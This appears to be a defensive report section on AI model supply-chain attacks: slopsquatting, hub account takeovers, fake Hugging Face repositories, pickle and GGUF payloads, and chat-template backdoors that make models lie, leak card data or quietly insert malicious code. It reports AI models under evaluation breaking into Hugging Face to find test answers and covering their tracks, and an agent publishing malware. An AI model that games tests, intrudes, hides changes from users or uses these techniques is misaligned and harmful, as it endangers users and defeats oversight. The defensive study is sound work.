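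Language models add another source of mistakes by sometimes recommending packages that don't exist. Registering such a name to catch people who follow the advice is called *slopsquatting*. People do try to install invented packages, as happened with the false name for Hugging Face's command-line tool that Herrera described.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented over 205,000 different names. The team then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. An attacker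 can therefore ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, note the names it repeatedly invents and register them.

Those models are now at least two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Newer models probably do better, especially if they can look up a package before recommending it. But once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup will succeed. And if a coding agent installs packages without asking, no engineer has a chance to notice something odd.

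Lock files and cooldowns offer little protection when an engineer or agent requests a package by the wrong name. A lock file records the wrong package just as it would the right one, and an attacker can register a name months before adding malware. An adopter can instead restrict engineers and agents to an internal list of approved packages. Someone then has to review every request, and engineers may look for ways around the list if reviews are slow.

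### Flaws in serving software

Software that runs models contains flaws that an attacker may be able to exploit without publishing anything. Exploiting one can give the attacker control of the server, including users' questions, the model's answers and sometimes the model files. A skilled team may need months to find a new flaw, but an attacker can use one that is already public in minutes if they find a server whose owner hasn't fixed it.

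Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied 529 publicly reported flaws in 77 open-source projects. They searched GitHub for popular, actively maintained LLM software, then collected reports of flaws in it from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws. Two researchers classified the flaws by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

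Most of the flaws (81.5%) were of kinds found in any software. The largest group, 22.9% of the total, let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program was supposed to use. Another 17.2% let an attacker insert commands or code, and 14.4% involved faulty access controls. The team classed the remaining 18.5% as specific to language models. In 28 cases the software loaded model files unsafely, and in seven it ran code hidden in a prompt template. One of the seven was in LiteLLM, where a malicious settings file supplied with a model could run code on the server. In another 24 cases, the software relied too heavily on the model's output, for example by executing whatever code the model wrote.

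About two-thirds of the 529 reports came from huntr, so the figures partly reflect which software its contributors chose to examine. Half of the flaws were in applications and the tools around them, such as chat interfaces, but serving software isn't necessarily safer.

Wang and colleagues also looked for LLM services that anyone could reach over the internet. Of the 63,243 that responded, 45.6% appeared to have at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Ollama (which runs models locally), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (for building AI applications) accounted for 91.6% of these services. The team inferred the flaws from version numbers and did not try to break in, so some of those flagged may have been safe. The count would not have included an assistant available only inside the insurer's network.

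Many services had several flaws, and the team counted each combination of a service and a flaw separately. It linked 81,294 of these combinations to damage to an important part of an LLM system:

| Possible damage | Share of the 81,294 combinations |
|---|---|
| Interrupting the service | 62.0% |
| Stealing or altering model files | 35.5% |
| Misusing the graphics processors that run the model | 21.1% |
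| Exposing or altering sensitive data | 18.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one flaw can do several kinds of damage. An intruder could alter model files after the download, so the serving software should check the files' hashes each time it loads them.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM components and that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. It similarly found no new kind of coding error. The most frequent error was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of data, with 22 each. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 18.5%, because they counted unsafe loading, an old error, as LLM-specific when the data was a model file.

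Shifat and colleagues then examined 100 of the advisories to see how each flaw exposed the wider system. An advisory could belong to several categories. Forty-four involved the supply chain, 20 involved models with excessive permissions, and 18 involved *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Seven advisories combined prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive permissions. In those cases, an attacker could influence what the model wrote, and the surrounding software would pass it on as a command.

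Keeping the service off the public internet and requiring a login block the easiest attacks. Installing updates promptly also helps, although about a fifth of the 295 advisories had no fix when the team collected them.

### Do scanners check large containers?

Adopters often package serving software and its libraries in a *container*, a bundle that runs the same way on any suitable server. A vulnerability scanner lists the software inside and looks up each version in a database of known flaws. The scan should reveal an outdated copy of Ollama, but not a flaw that nobody has reported.

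Containers for AI can be too big for registries to scan, as Herrera's team found in 2024. Docker Hub and Quay.io limited the size of the layers they would scan, which are the pieces from which a container is built. In the example that ControlPlane published, a container of 10.8 gibibytes showed only the message "Layer(s) too large" and no results. Either registry may have changed its scanner since then, so the same limits may not apply. An adopter should check that its own containers produce actual results, because a hurried engineer could mistake missing results for a clean scan.

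The limit is easy to avoid. An adopter can store the weights separately, which makes the container much smaller, and scan the lock file directly, as Herrera recommended. A lock file is only text, so its size does not depend on the size of the model. It covers only the packages that the installer manages, so other programs in the container need a separate scan.

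## How can a published model be replaced or imitated?

A lock file fixes the version of every package an application uses, but it usually has no entry for the model. The application downloads the model from the hub by name, in the form *account/model*. An attacker who controls that download doesn't have to change the insurer's code or packages. The attacker might steal the model developer's account, break into the hub, or register an account name that its owner has given up. Publishing a copy that people mistake for the real model is easier still.

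### How one changed file reaches many users

Hugging Face keeps each model in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. Git stores every version of the files as a *commit*, labeled with a hash computed from the files and their history. A program can request a particular commit. If it gives only the model's name, Hugging Face's standard library fetches the newest commit. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that this can bring in a malicious version automatically.

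Suppose the insurer rents extra servers on busy mornings, and each new server downloads its own copy of the model. If an attacker changed the model overnight, the new servers would run the attacker's version even though nobody at the insurer had updated anything. Servers already running from the day before would still use the version the insurer had tested. The same would happen at every other company that fetches the model by name, and there may be thousands of them for a popular model.

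*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in code that uses language models, includes the failure to specify a model version, because a system's behaviour can then change while its source code stays the same. Hosted models have this problem too, since a general name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to different versions over time. Leaving the version unspecified does have the advantage that users receive corrections automatically.

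An attacker used later updates this way in November 2026. An account called Mir2k had published two "uncensored" models as GGUF files, each with an inactive Windows remote-control program hidden at the end. Days later, on 26 November, the account changed both chat templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the case, along with a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face.

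Copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that activated it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Software that fetched the newest version after that date would have received both. The two models were downloaded 1,946 times in total, but there were probably far fewer victims because a user still had to run the command. Someone who tested the models in their first few days would have seen them behave normally.

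### Stealing the right to change a model

Mir2k could only reach people who chose models from an unknown account. To change a well-known model, an attacker needs access to the developer's account, and the stored tokens that Herrera described are one way to get it. Malware of the kind that spread through LiteLLM already searches computers for stored keys.

At a large developer, many people may hold tokens that would let an attacker replace a model. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) pointed out that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could change any model the organisation owned. An attacker who wanted to change the most popular model could therefore target the least careful employee with that permission, even one who had never worked on that model. The study also warned that an attacker could make changes under a real maintainer's name, because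 hardly anyone signed their commits.

An attacker can also exploit the hub's own tools. Hugging Face has a bot that offers to convert older models to safetensors. The security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker who impersonated the bot could replace users' models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. A developer who is used to the bot might accept the attacker's change without much thought.

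A replaced model is harder to spot than a malicious package. Outsiders found the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours, partly because they could read the code. If a model's weights were replaced, they would see only a new commit. The developer might still notice a commit that none of its staff had made.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder who controlled the hub's storage could replace any model on it without stealing a developer's token. In July 2026, intruders got far enough into Hugging Face to make this a practical concern.

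The intruders got in by uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers process uploaded datasets automatically. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the dataset exploited two flaws in that process, one in how it handled loading code that comes with a dataset and the other in how it handled the dataset's configuration file. Together, the flaws let the intruders run code on a server that processes datasets. They then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud services, and used them to move into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend.

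The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* identifies the intruders as OpenAI models under evaluation, which had apparently gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. The companies' first accounts of how the models got in differed. Hugging Face described a malicious dataset, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

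Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruders were most active on Saturday 11 July, when they took 7,677 actions and spread through the clusters and the network. On Sunday they reached the internal network and source control, the system that holds a company's code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They spent the last day copying data out, trying to keep their access and clearing up after themselves.

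Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, eventually connected the signals. The company then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help analyse the logs, which took hours rather than days. It found that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, and it checked that its published packages and container images were clean.

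That is good news for adopters, but it doesn't show whether the intruders could have altered a model. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that nobody had the access to publish one. The intruders also had little reason to change a model if they only wanted test answers. A spy who had reached the same systems might have wanted only to replace one popular model, which would have left far fewer than 17,000 actions for anyone to notice.

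Most adopters have to rely on the company's assurance that the public models are unchanged. An adopter that had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could check by downloading the model again and comparing the hashes.

Hugging Face has since closed both routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

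### Claiming an abandoned account name

An attacker may be able to get a trusted name without breaking into anything. Unit 42 found that after the owner of a Hugging Face account deleted it, anyone could register the account's name. The new owner could then upload a model under the same name as one of the old ones, and programs that still requested the old model would receive the new one. Unit 42 calls this *model namespace reuse*.

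If the developer of the insurer's model deleted its account, the insurer would probably notice, because new downloads would fail until somebody claimed the name. A replacement is harder to spot if the model has first been transferred. Suppose another company buys the developer and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the insurer's software keeps working. The buyer then deletes the old account because it seems to have no further use. If an attacker registers that account name and uploads a model under the old name, the redirect stops and the insurer gets the attacker's model without any interruption.

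Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. The researchers searched each catalogue for models whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each service, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model under it with code that would connect back to their own computers. On Vertex AI, this gave them control of the container running the model, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, it gave them the permissions of the service running the model, a possible first step into a customer's wider systems. They removed the code after the tests.

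A customer of either service could have received a false model from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue without visiting Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found vulnerable names in Kaggle (Google's site for sharing models and datasets) and in thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known.

Unit 42 reports one fix, by Google. Since the researchers contacted it in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocked customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that the underlying problem remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. An attacker may still be able to take over an abandoned name.

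### Publishing a convincing copy

Most people who want to imitate a model don't need its real name. OpenAI publishes its Privacy Filter model under its own account. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a close lookalike, which became the top trending repository on Hugging Face within 18 hours.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the account had copied OpenAI's documentation almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real technical document. The important difference was an instruction to run a small program from the repository. The program printed false training messages to look like ordinary loading code, then fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, the command installed software that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems it failed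 without showing an error.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, but HiddenLayer thinks both figures were almost certainly inflated. 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. An attacker can evidently fake the popularity that users take as a sign of safety, and the repository appeared on the site's trending list for a while.

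HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained almost the same malicious program. They had appeared two weeks earlier under names that suggested popular models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several Qwen conversions. Hugging Face removed the false privacy filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

A larger campaign began in September and targeted companies' servers. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, an older model family from Alibaba. The attacker seems to have been looking for people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

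The most popular copy contained no model. By 28 October, it accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. If a user had allowed the loading software to run Python code supplied with the copy, the code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker and was disguised as part of Linux. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

Hugging Face's automated scanners, supplied by the companies Protect AI and JFrog, checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what this Python code would do. Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days.

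Pluto estimates that the attacker earned only about $5,000 from all this. At least some victims reacted quickly. Nine machines that apparently belonged to one cluster started generating cryptocurrency together and stopped about six minutes later. But an attacker who can run a cryptocurrency program on a company's server could usually copy its data instead.

AI agents may make such copies even easier to produce. In November JFrog caught one publishing a fake Llama model whose files were a program for stealing credentials. The agent had tested the program on its own machine and so published its own passwords, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Five hours later the same account published another fake model under a new name, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog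 found no sign of real victims.

These attacks were hasty. The copies contained no model, so a user who wanted to filter private data or test Qwen2 would soon have noticed that they didn't work. A patient adversary would publish a working copy first.

### Pinning the version that was tested

Pinning protects an adopter against later changes, whoever makes them. The insurer could do it in four steps:

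1. Find the model through a link on the developer's own website, and not through a search or a trending list.
2. Note the full hash of the commit it tests, and have its software ask for that commit every time.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file, including the settings and chat template, and keep the list somewhere outside the hub.
4. Compute the hashes again before each load, and refuse to start if any of them differs.

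The last two steps matter because a commit hash only specifies which version the hub should send. If an intruder had altered the hub's storage, the hub might send something else. *ASCENT* (2026), a research paper on how models handle long texts, uses this kind of check in its experiments. Every model comes from a recorded commit. For the main set-ups, the researchers also recorded the size and SHA-256 hash of each weight file, and their software recomputes the hashes before loading and stops if any don't match.

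Pinning would also defeat an attacker who reuses an abandoned name. The attacker's new repository would not contain the commit the insurer requested, so the download would fail. The attacker could make it succeed only by uploading the original version, which would be harmless.

For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends going further and keeping a checked copy of the whole repository in the adopter's own storage, so that deleting, renaming or altering the original does not affect the running system. The adopter also has to find every place where its code refers to a model. Unit 42 found reusable names in default settings, comments and example notebooks, which a company's inventory of models could easily leave out.

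Like a cooldown, pinning delays legitimate fixes, and a busy team may put off testing a new version for months. Pinning can also keep malicious files in place, as it would have with XZ Utils. Someone who pinned the first version of a Mir2k model would have avoided the altered template but kept the file with the hidden program.

A pinned repository can still contain a program that fetches instructions from somewhere else. The false privacy filter contained such a program, and HiddenLayer notes that the attacker could change what the malware did without editing the repository. Every hash would still have matched after such a change. An adopter can prevent this by not running code that comes with a model, or by loading the model on a machine with no internet access.

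Hashes also help find further copies of a file already identified as malicious. After Düzgün published the November findings, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the files was still available from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads, although Hugging Face had by then disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found. The site identified the file by its published SHA-256 hash, without downloading the model. An attacker can avoid such a match by changing one byte of the file.

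### Signing models

The insurer still needs to know that its first download is genuine. Checking the file against a hash on the model's page isn't enough, because an attacker who had taken over the page could change the hash too. A signature avoids this problem, as long as the signing key isn't kept on the hub.

Several companies and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) have agreed on a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer's software hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. The adopter's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

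One signature can cover a model's weights, settings and tokenizer. If it also covers the chat template, an attacker can't substitute another template without invalidating the signature.

Developers can sign models with keys they already have, but they must then keep the secret key safe for years and get the public key to everyone who needs it. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes most of this work. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key. The certificate expires within minutes, so a thief who finds the key later can't use it. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which the developer can search for signatures they didn't make.

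The adopter has to specify whose signature it expects. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require both the signer's identity and the service that verifies it. Whoever ran the Open-OSS account could have signed the false privacy filter with a valid signature of their own, and the check would have failed only if the user had specified OpenAI as the expected signer. The adopter should get the expected identity from the developer's website, because an attacker could put a false one in the copied documentation.

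Adoption of model signing is uneven. Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it has built the format into NGC and worked with Kaggle to make signing easier for people who publish there. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published a guide to signing that sets out maturity levels for companies to work through.

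Hugging Face is much larger than either catalogue, but the figures for it are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Even those signatures were hard for an outsider to verify because the hub did not publish its users' public keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the label that Hugging Face displayed, which an intruder in control of the hub might also have been able to change. Both studies measured an older kind of signature, and more developers may sign their models now. Nvidia would be well placed to encourage signing if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through. As long as unsigned models are common, an adopter can't treat a missing signature as a sign of tampering.

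### What a valid signature leaves open

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended. This slightly overstates what signing can confirm, since a developer who didn't know that an outsider had poisoned the training data would still sign the model.

The signer may also be the attacker, as Jia Tan would have been at XZ Utils. Short-lived keys don't fully protect an honest developer's signing process. An attacker who got inside it, as one did with TanStack's release system, could obtain a valid certificate from Sigstore. The public log would then contain a signature the developer hadn't authorised, but someone would have to look for it.

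If a developer withdraws a model because of a serious flaw, the model's signature normally remains valid, so an attacker could offer the withdrawn version as the current one. An adopter that had pinned the corrected version would notice the difference.

| How the false model arrives | Pinned commit and recorded hashes | Signature from the expected developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen hub account | Stop a later replacement, but not a false first download | Stops both, unless the attacker can also sign |
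| Breach of the hub | Same, if the adopter keeps the hashes elsewhere | Same, if the signing system is separate from the hub |
| Reused account name | Stop the download | Stops it, if the adopter still expects the original developer |
| Copy under another name | No help if the adopter pins the copy | Exposes the copy |
| Malicious developer | No help if the first version is malicious | No help |
| Compromised signing process | Stop later changes until the adopter updates | No help |

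An adopter that uses both checks is fairly well protected against outsiders who want to swap one model for another, but neither check covers what the genuine files do when someone loads them.

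## What can an attacker put in a model file besides the weights?

Even if the insurer has the files it meant to download, and their hashes and signature match, those files can contain more than weights. Some formats run code when a program opens them, some leave room for data that no program reads, and most chat models come with a template that can add text to every conversation. An attacker can use any of these without knowing how to train a model.

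### Pickle files

Pickle saves a trained Python model, which has many parts, as a short program for rebuilding it. Unit 42 explains that Python runs this program whenever someone loads the file. The instructions are simple, such as storing a value, importing a function by name, or calling that function with the stored values. Python carries out the call in the same way whether the function builds a table of weights or, in a malicious file, runs a command on the computer.

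Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298* explains that this behavior is intentional, because complicated objects need their own instructions for saving and rebuilding. The command runs with the permissions of the program that loaded the model, which are often broad on a production server.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces pickle's popularity to 2018, when PyTorch adopted it as its official format for saving models. Attackers have since used it on Hugging Face, where the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models that it named "nullifAI". The models gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded them (heise online, *Hugging Face*).

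In March 2026 somebody uploaded a pickle file that did the same, disguised as a Qwen2 model. It was 10.2 kilobytes, far too small for a language model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads. When it was discovered, every scanner on the site had either found no problem or not yet checked it.

Safetensors avoids this by leaving out the program. The file starts with a list of its tables, giving the size and position of each, and the rest is numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

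PyTorch has also made pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, it loads a file by default only if every function the file calls is on an approved list, but some legitimate models need other functions. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a test in which this restricted loader rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face. Users can turn the restriction off, and some popular model providers require them to.

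### What pickle scanners catch

Most pickle scanners read the program in the file without running it and check each function it calls against a list. If the list contains forbidden functions, the scanner will miss any dangerous function not on it. A list of approved functions catches more but also flags harmless models. Other scanners load the model in an isolated environment and monitor what it does to the computer. This takes more computing power, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects such an environment.

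Liu and colleagues searched for gaps in these scanners and found 22 ways that five common libraries can end up loading a pickle. Existing scanners missed 19 of them. They also found 133 functions in ordinary Python libraries that an attacker could use in place of the forbidden ones. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of these functions. They told the companies concerned, and several acknowledged the findings.

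Pradhan and colleagues later inserted malicious code into 1,000 harmless models in three different ways, which produced 3,000 malicious models. They tested five open-source tools on these and on 3,000 harmless models:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | False alarms, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
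| Fickling | List of approved functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of approved functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches | 2,681 | 0 |

The two zeros make the threat look worse than it is, because the researchers designed the attacks to get past scanners, and PickleScan caught several older attacks in the same study. All three new attacks also depend on the victim installing a package or downloading an extra file along with the model. Requests to do so are common on Hugging Face, but a careful adopter could refuse them.

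One of the three attacks replaces a part of Python that scanners trust. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped only 39 of the 1,000 models that used this attack. When the team uploaded examples of all three attacks to Hugging Face, this one got past all five of the site's scanners, and one scanner flagged the other two.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle file is safe, especially if the attacker can test it on the same scanners before uploading it. The insurer would do better to refuse pickle files. If it needs a model that exists only as a pickle, it can convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or company data.

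### Python code that comes with a model

Some repositories also contain ordinary Python files. Loading libraries include code for well-known model designs, but the developer of a new design has to supply the code for using the weights. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user turns on the *trust_remote_code* option. Once it runs, the code can do anything the user's own programs can do.

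*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Most of these models generate text, and one is DeepSeek-R1, among the best-known open-weight models of 2025. Datasets can come with loading code too, and the July 2026 intruders at Hugging Face exploited this, among other things.

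Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan and three other file scanners over the repositories. The scanners reported nothing in the code that would run when a model is loaded, mainly because they are built to examine saved model files, not the Python code stored alongside them. Bandit, an ordinary checker for Python code, found at least one questionable pattern in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most of these patterns were signs of careless programming, not of an attack.

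Unlike weights, this code is readable. The insurer's engineers could review it and pin the commit they reviewed, so that later changes couldn't affect them. They could also choose a model whose design the library already supports and leave the option off.

### Getting around the permission

Leaving the option off is safe only if the library enforces that setting. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that let a repository run code without permission.

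Diffusers, a library that loads models for generating images, video and sound, has about seven million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, found that it first fetched a model's configuration and stopped if it found signs of custom code and the user hadn't given permission. Otherwise it downloaded the remaining files and worked out again what to load, but didn't repeat the permission check. An attacker could therefore publish a repository that appeared to have no custom code during the check but had some when the library loaded it.

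An attacker could do this by giving the file a name that the check ignored but the loader accepted. An attacker who controlled a popular repository could also add the code in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the library's two requests, then remove it. The attacker couldn't aim this at a chosen company, but repeating it on a model with many daily downloads would eventually catch someone. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* records three more variants with the same cause, including one in which the model came from one repository and the attacker's code from another.

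On 19 March 2026, Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws they had found, and at the end of April Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, which checks permission when the library loads the code. Pinning a commit would also have prevented the timing attack, because both requests would then have fetched the same version.

The insurer's assistant works with text, so it would more likely use Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in Transformers that an attacker could exploit through a model's configuration file, which is plain text. If the file used a setting meant only for the library's internal use to name another repository, Transformers downloaded code from that repository and ran it without a warning, even with *trust_remote_code* off. The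 model's own repository didn't need to contain a pickle file or any Python code.

The flaw affected versions released from late August 2025 until the fix on 4 March 2026. An attacker could exploit it only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions during that period, but only about 1.7 million of kernels. The smaller figure is a better guide to how many installations were exposed, though it also counts repeated downloads by automated systems. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

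A model with this malicious setting could have had safe safetensors weights. Safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but the library also reads the configuration, and a flaw in how it does so can let an attacker run code. An adopter should therefore load a new model for the first time on a machine with no internet access and no stored credentials. The attack on Transformers would have failed there, because the library had to download the attacker's code. In Mascellino (2026), *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the security chief Jeremy Powell also recommends controlling outgoing traffic, segmenting networks and protecting credentials.

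### The models built by an AI agent

In November 2026, JFrog caught an AI agent publishing a fake Llama model that combined several of these methods. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent was called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

The model had three ways to start its credential-stealing program. One was custom Python code, which needed the user's permission to run. Another was a pair of pickle files, which PyTorch's default settings block. The third was a chat template written to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates. That environment blocks the attempt, but some other serving software processes templates without such restrictions.

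The program collected passwords and keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that monitors its network might not notice, since it would expect a server that loads models to contact Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the site but not upload to it.

The agent's second model contained no weights, avoided pickle scanning and drew no warning from Hugging Face. It searched for settings that suggest the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving system. The case shows that an agent can build and publish such models, but there are no known victims, so it doesn't show that an agent can get anyone to use them.

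### Data that no loader reads

An attacker can also use a model file just to carry a program past a company's defences. A GGUF file has a header that gives the position and size of each table of weights, and the loader reads only the header and those tables. If the last table ends at byte 8,000,000,000 and the file is 8,005,000,000 bytes long, the loader never reads the last five million bytes. An attacker can put a complete program there without changing how the model works.

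The hidden program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. In the two Mir2k models, the altered template made the model show users a command to do this. Düzgün found about half a megabyte of filler after the program in the first model, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes of the file would have missed the program. In the second model, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

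An adopter can find this kind of hidden data by comparing the file's length with the length its header implies. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, looks for such data without running anything, and can rebuild the file without it, leaving the weights unchanged. The safetensors loader has a similar check built in and rejects any file whose listed tables don't fill it exactly.

An attacker can also hide data inside the weights. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study, hid malware in the least significant digits of each number, where a change makes almost no difference to the model. Safetensors does not prevent this, because the altered weights are still ordinary numbers. Quantizing the model would normally destroy the hidden data, since it rounds those digits away.

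### Instructions in the chat template

The attacks described so far aim to run code on the adopter's computer. A chat template can help an attacker without doing that, because it adds some of the text the model reads. Fogel and colleagues studied how an attacker could use a template to give the model secret instructions.

In this scenario, the attacker downloads a clean GGUF model, replaces its chat template and republishes the file with the weights unchanged. The attacker has no access to the training data or to the victim's servers. The victim downloads the file and assumes that its template is the original.

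The altered template contains a condition. Let *T* be the original template, *m* the conversation, *t* the trigger and *p* the attacker's instruction. The altered template *T′* then produces:

- *T′*(*m*) = *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *t*
- *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), if it doesn't

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template, so testing its answers can't reveal a difference unless the tester happens to use the trigger. When the trigger is present, the altered template places the attacker's instruction, which the user never sees, before the insurer's own, in the position where models are trained to give instructions the most weight.

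The trigger can be a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, such as a request to check a claim for fraud, so the attacker doesn't have to send it. The change to the template takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can be hundreds of lines long.

The team tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give believable wrong answers.

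The models averaged 90% accuracy with the original template and no trigger. Adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed this by less than two percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 15%. The Qwen models were the most accurate, at 25%, while the largest Llama model got almost everything wrong. The mistakes were also hard to spot. For example, one model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest" when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become.

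In a second test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so about 90% of the time when asked to show the address, 81% when asked to hide it in the answer's formatting, and 67% when asked to encode it. They never included it unless both the altered template and the trigger were present.

The choice of serving software made little difference. The team repeated the tests on three of the models using four programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the success rate differed by less than 5% on average. All four programs process the template before passing any input to the model.

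None of the eighteen models is recent. Newer ones may resist better, but Fogel and colleagues found that models which follow instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit. They did not establish that one causes the other.

### Tests on agents

If a model is connected to tools, an altered template can make it leak private data as well as give wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues put an altered template into a model that controlled a web browser and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was text that appears on any checkout page, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing.

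The team also tested OpenHands, a widely used programming agent. When the developer asked it to prepare an application for release, it did the work but also added a line that loaded the attacker's script. The agent didn't mention the line in its summary. Anyone who later opened the application would have run the script, including people who had never used the model. The test had only five trials for each condition, so it shows that the attack can work but gives a poor estimate of how often.

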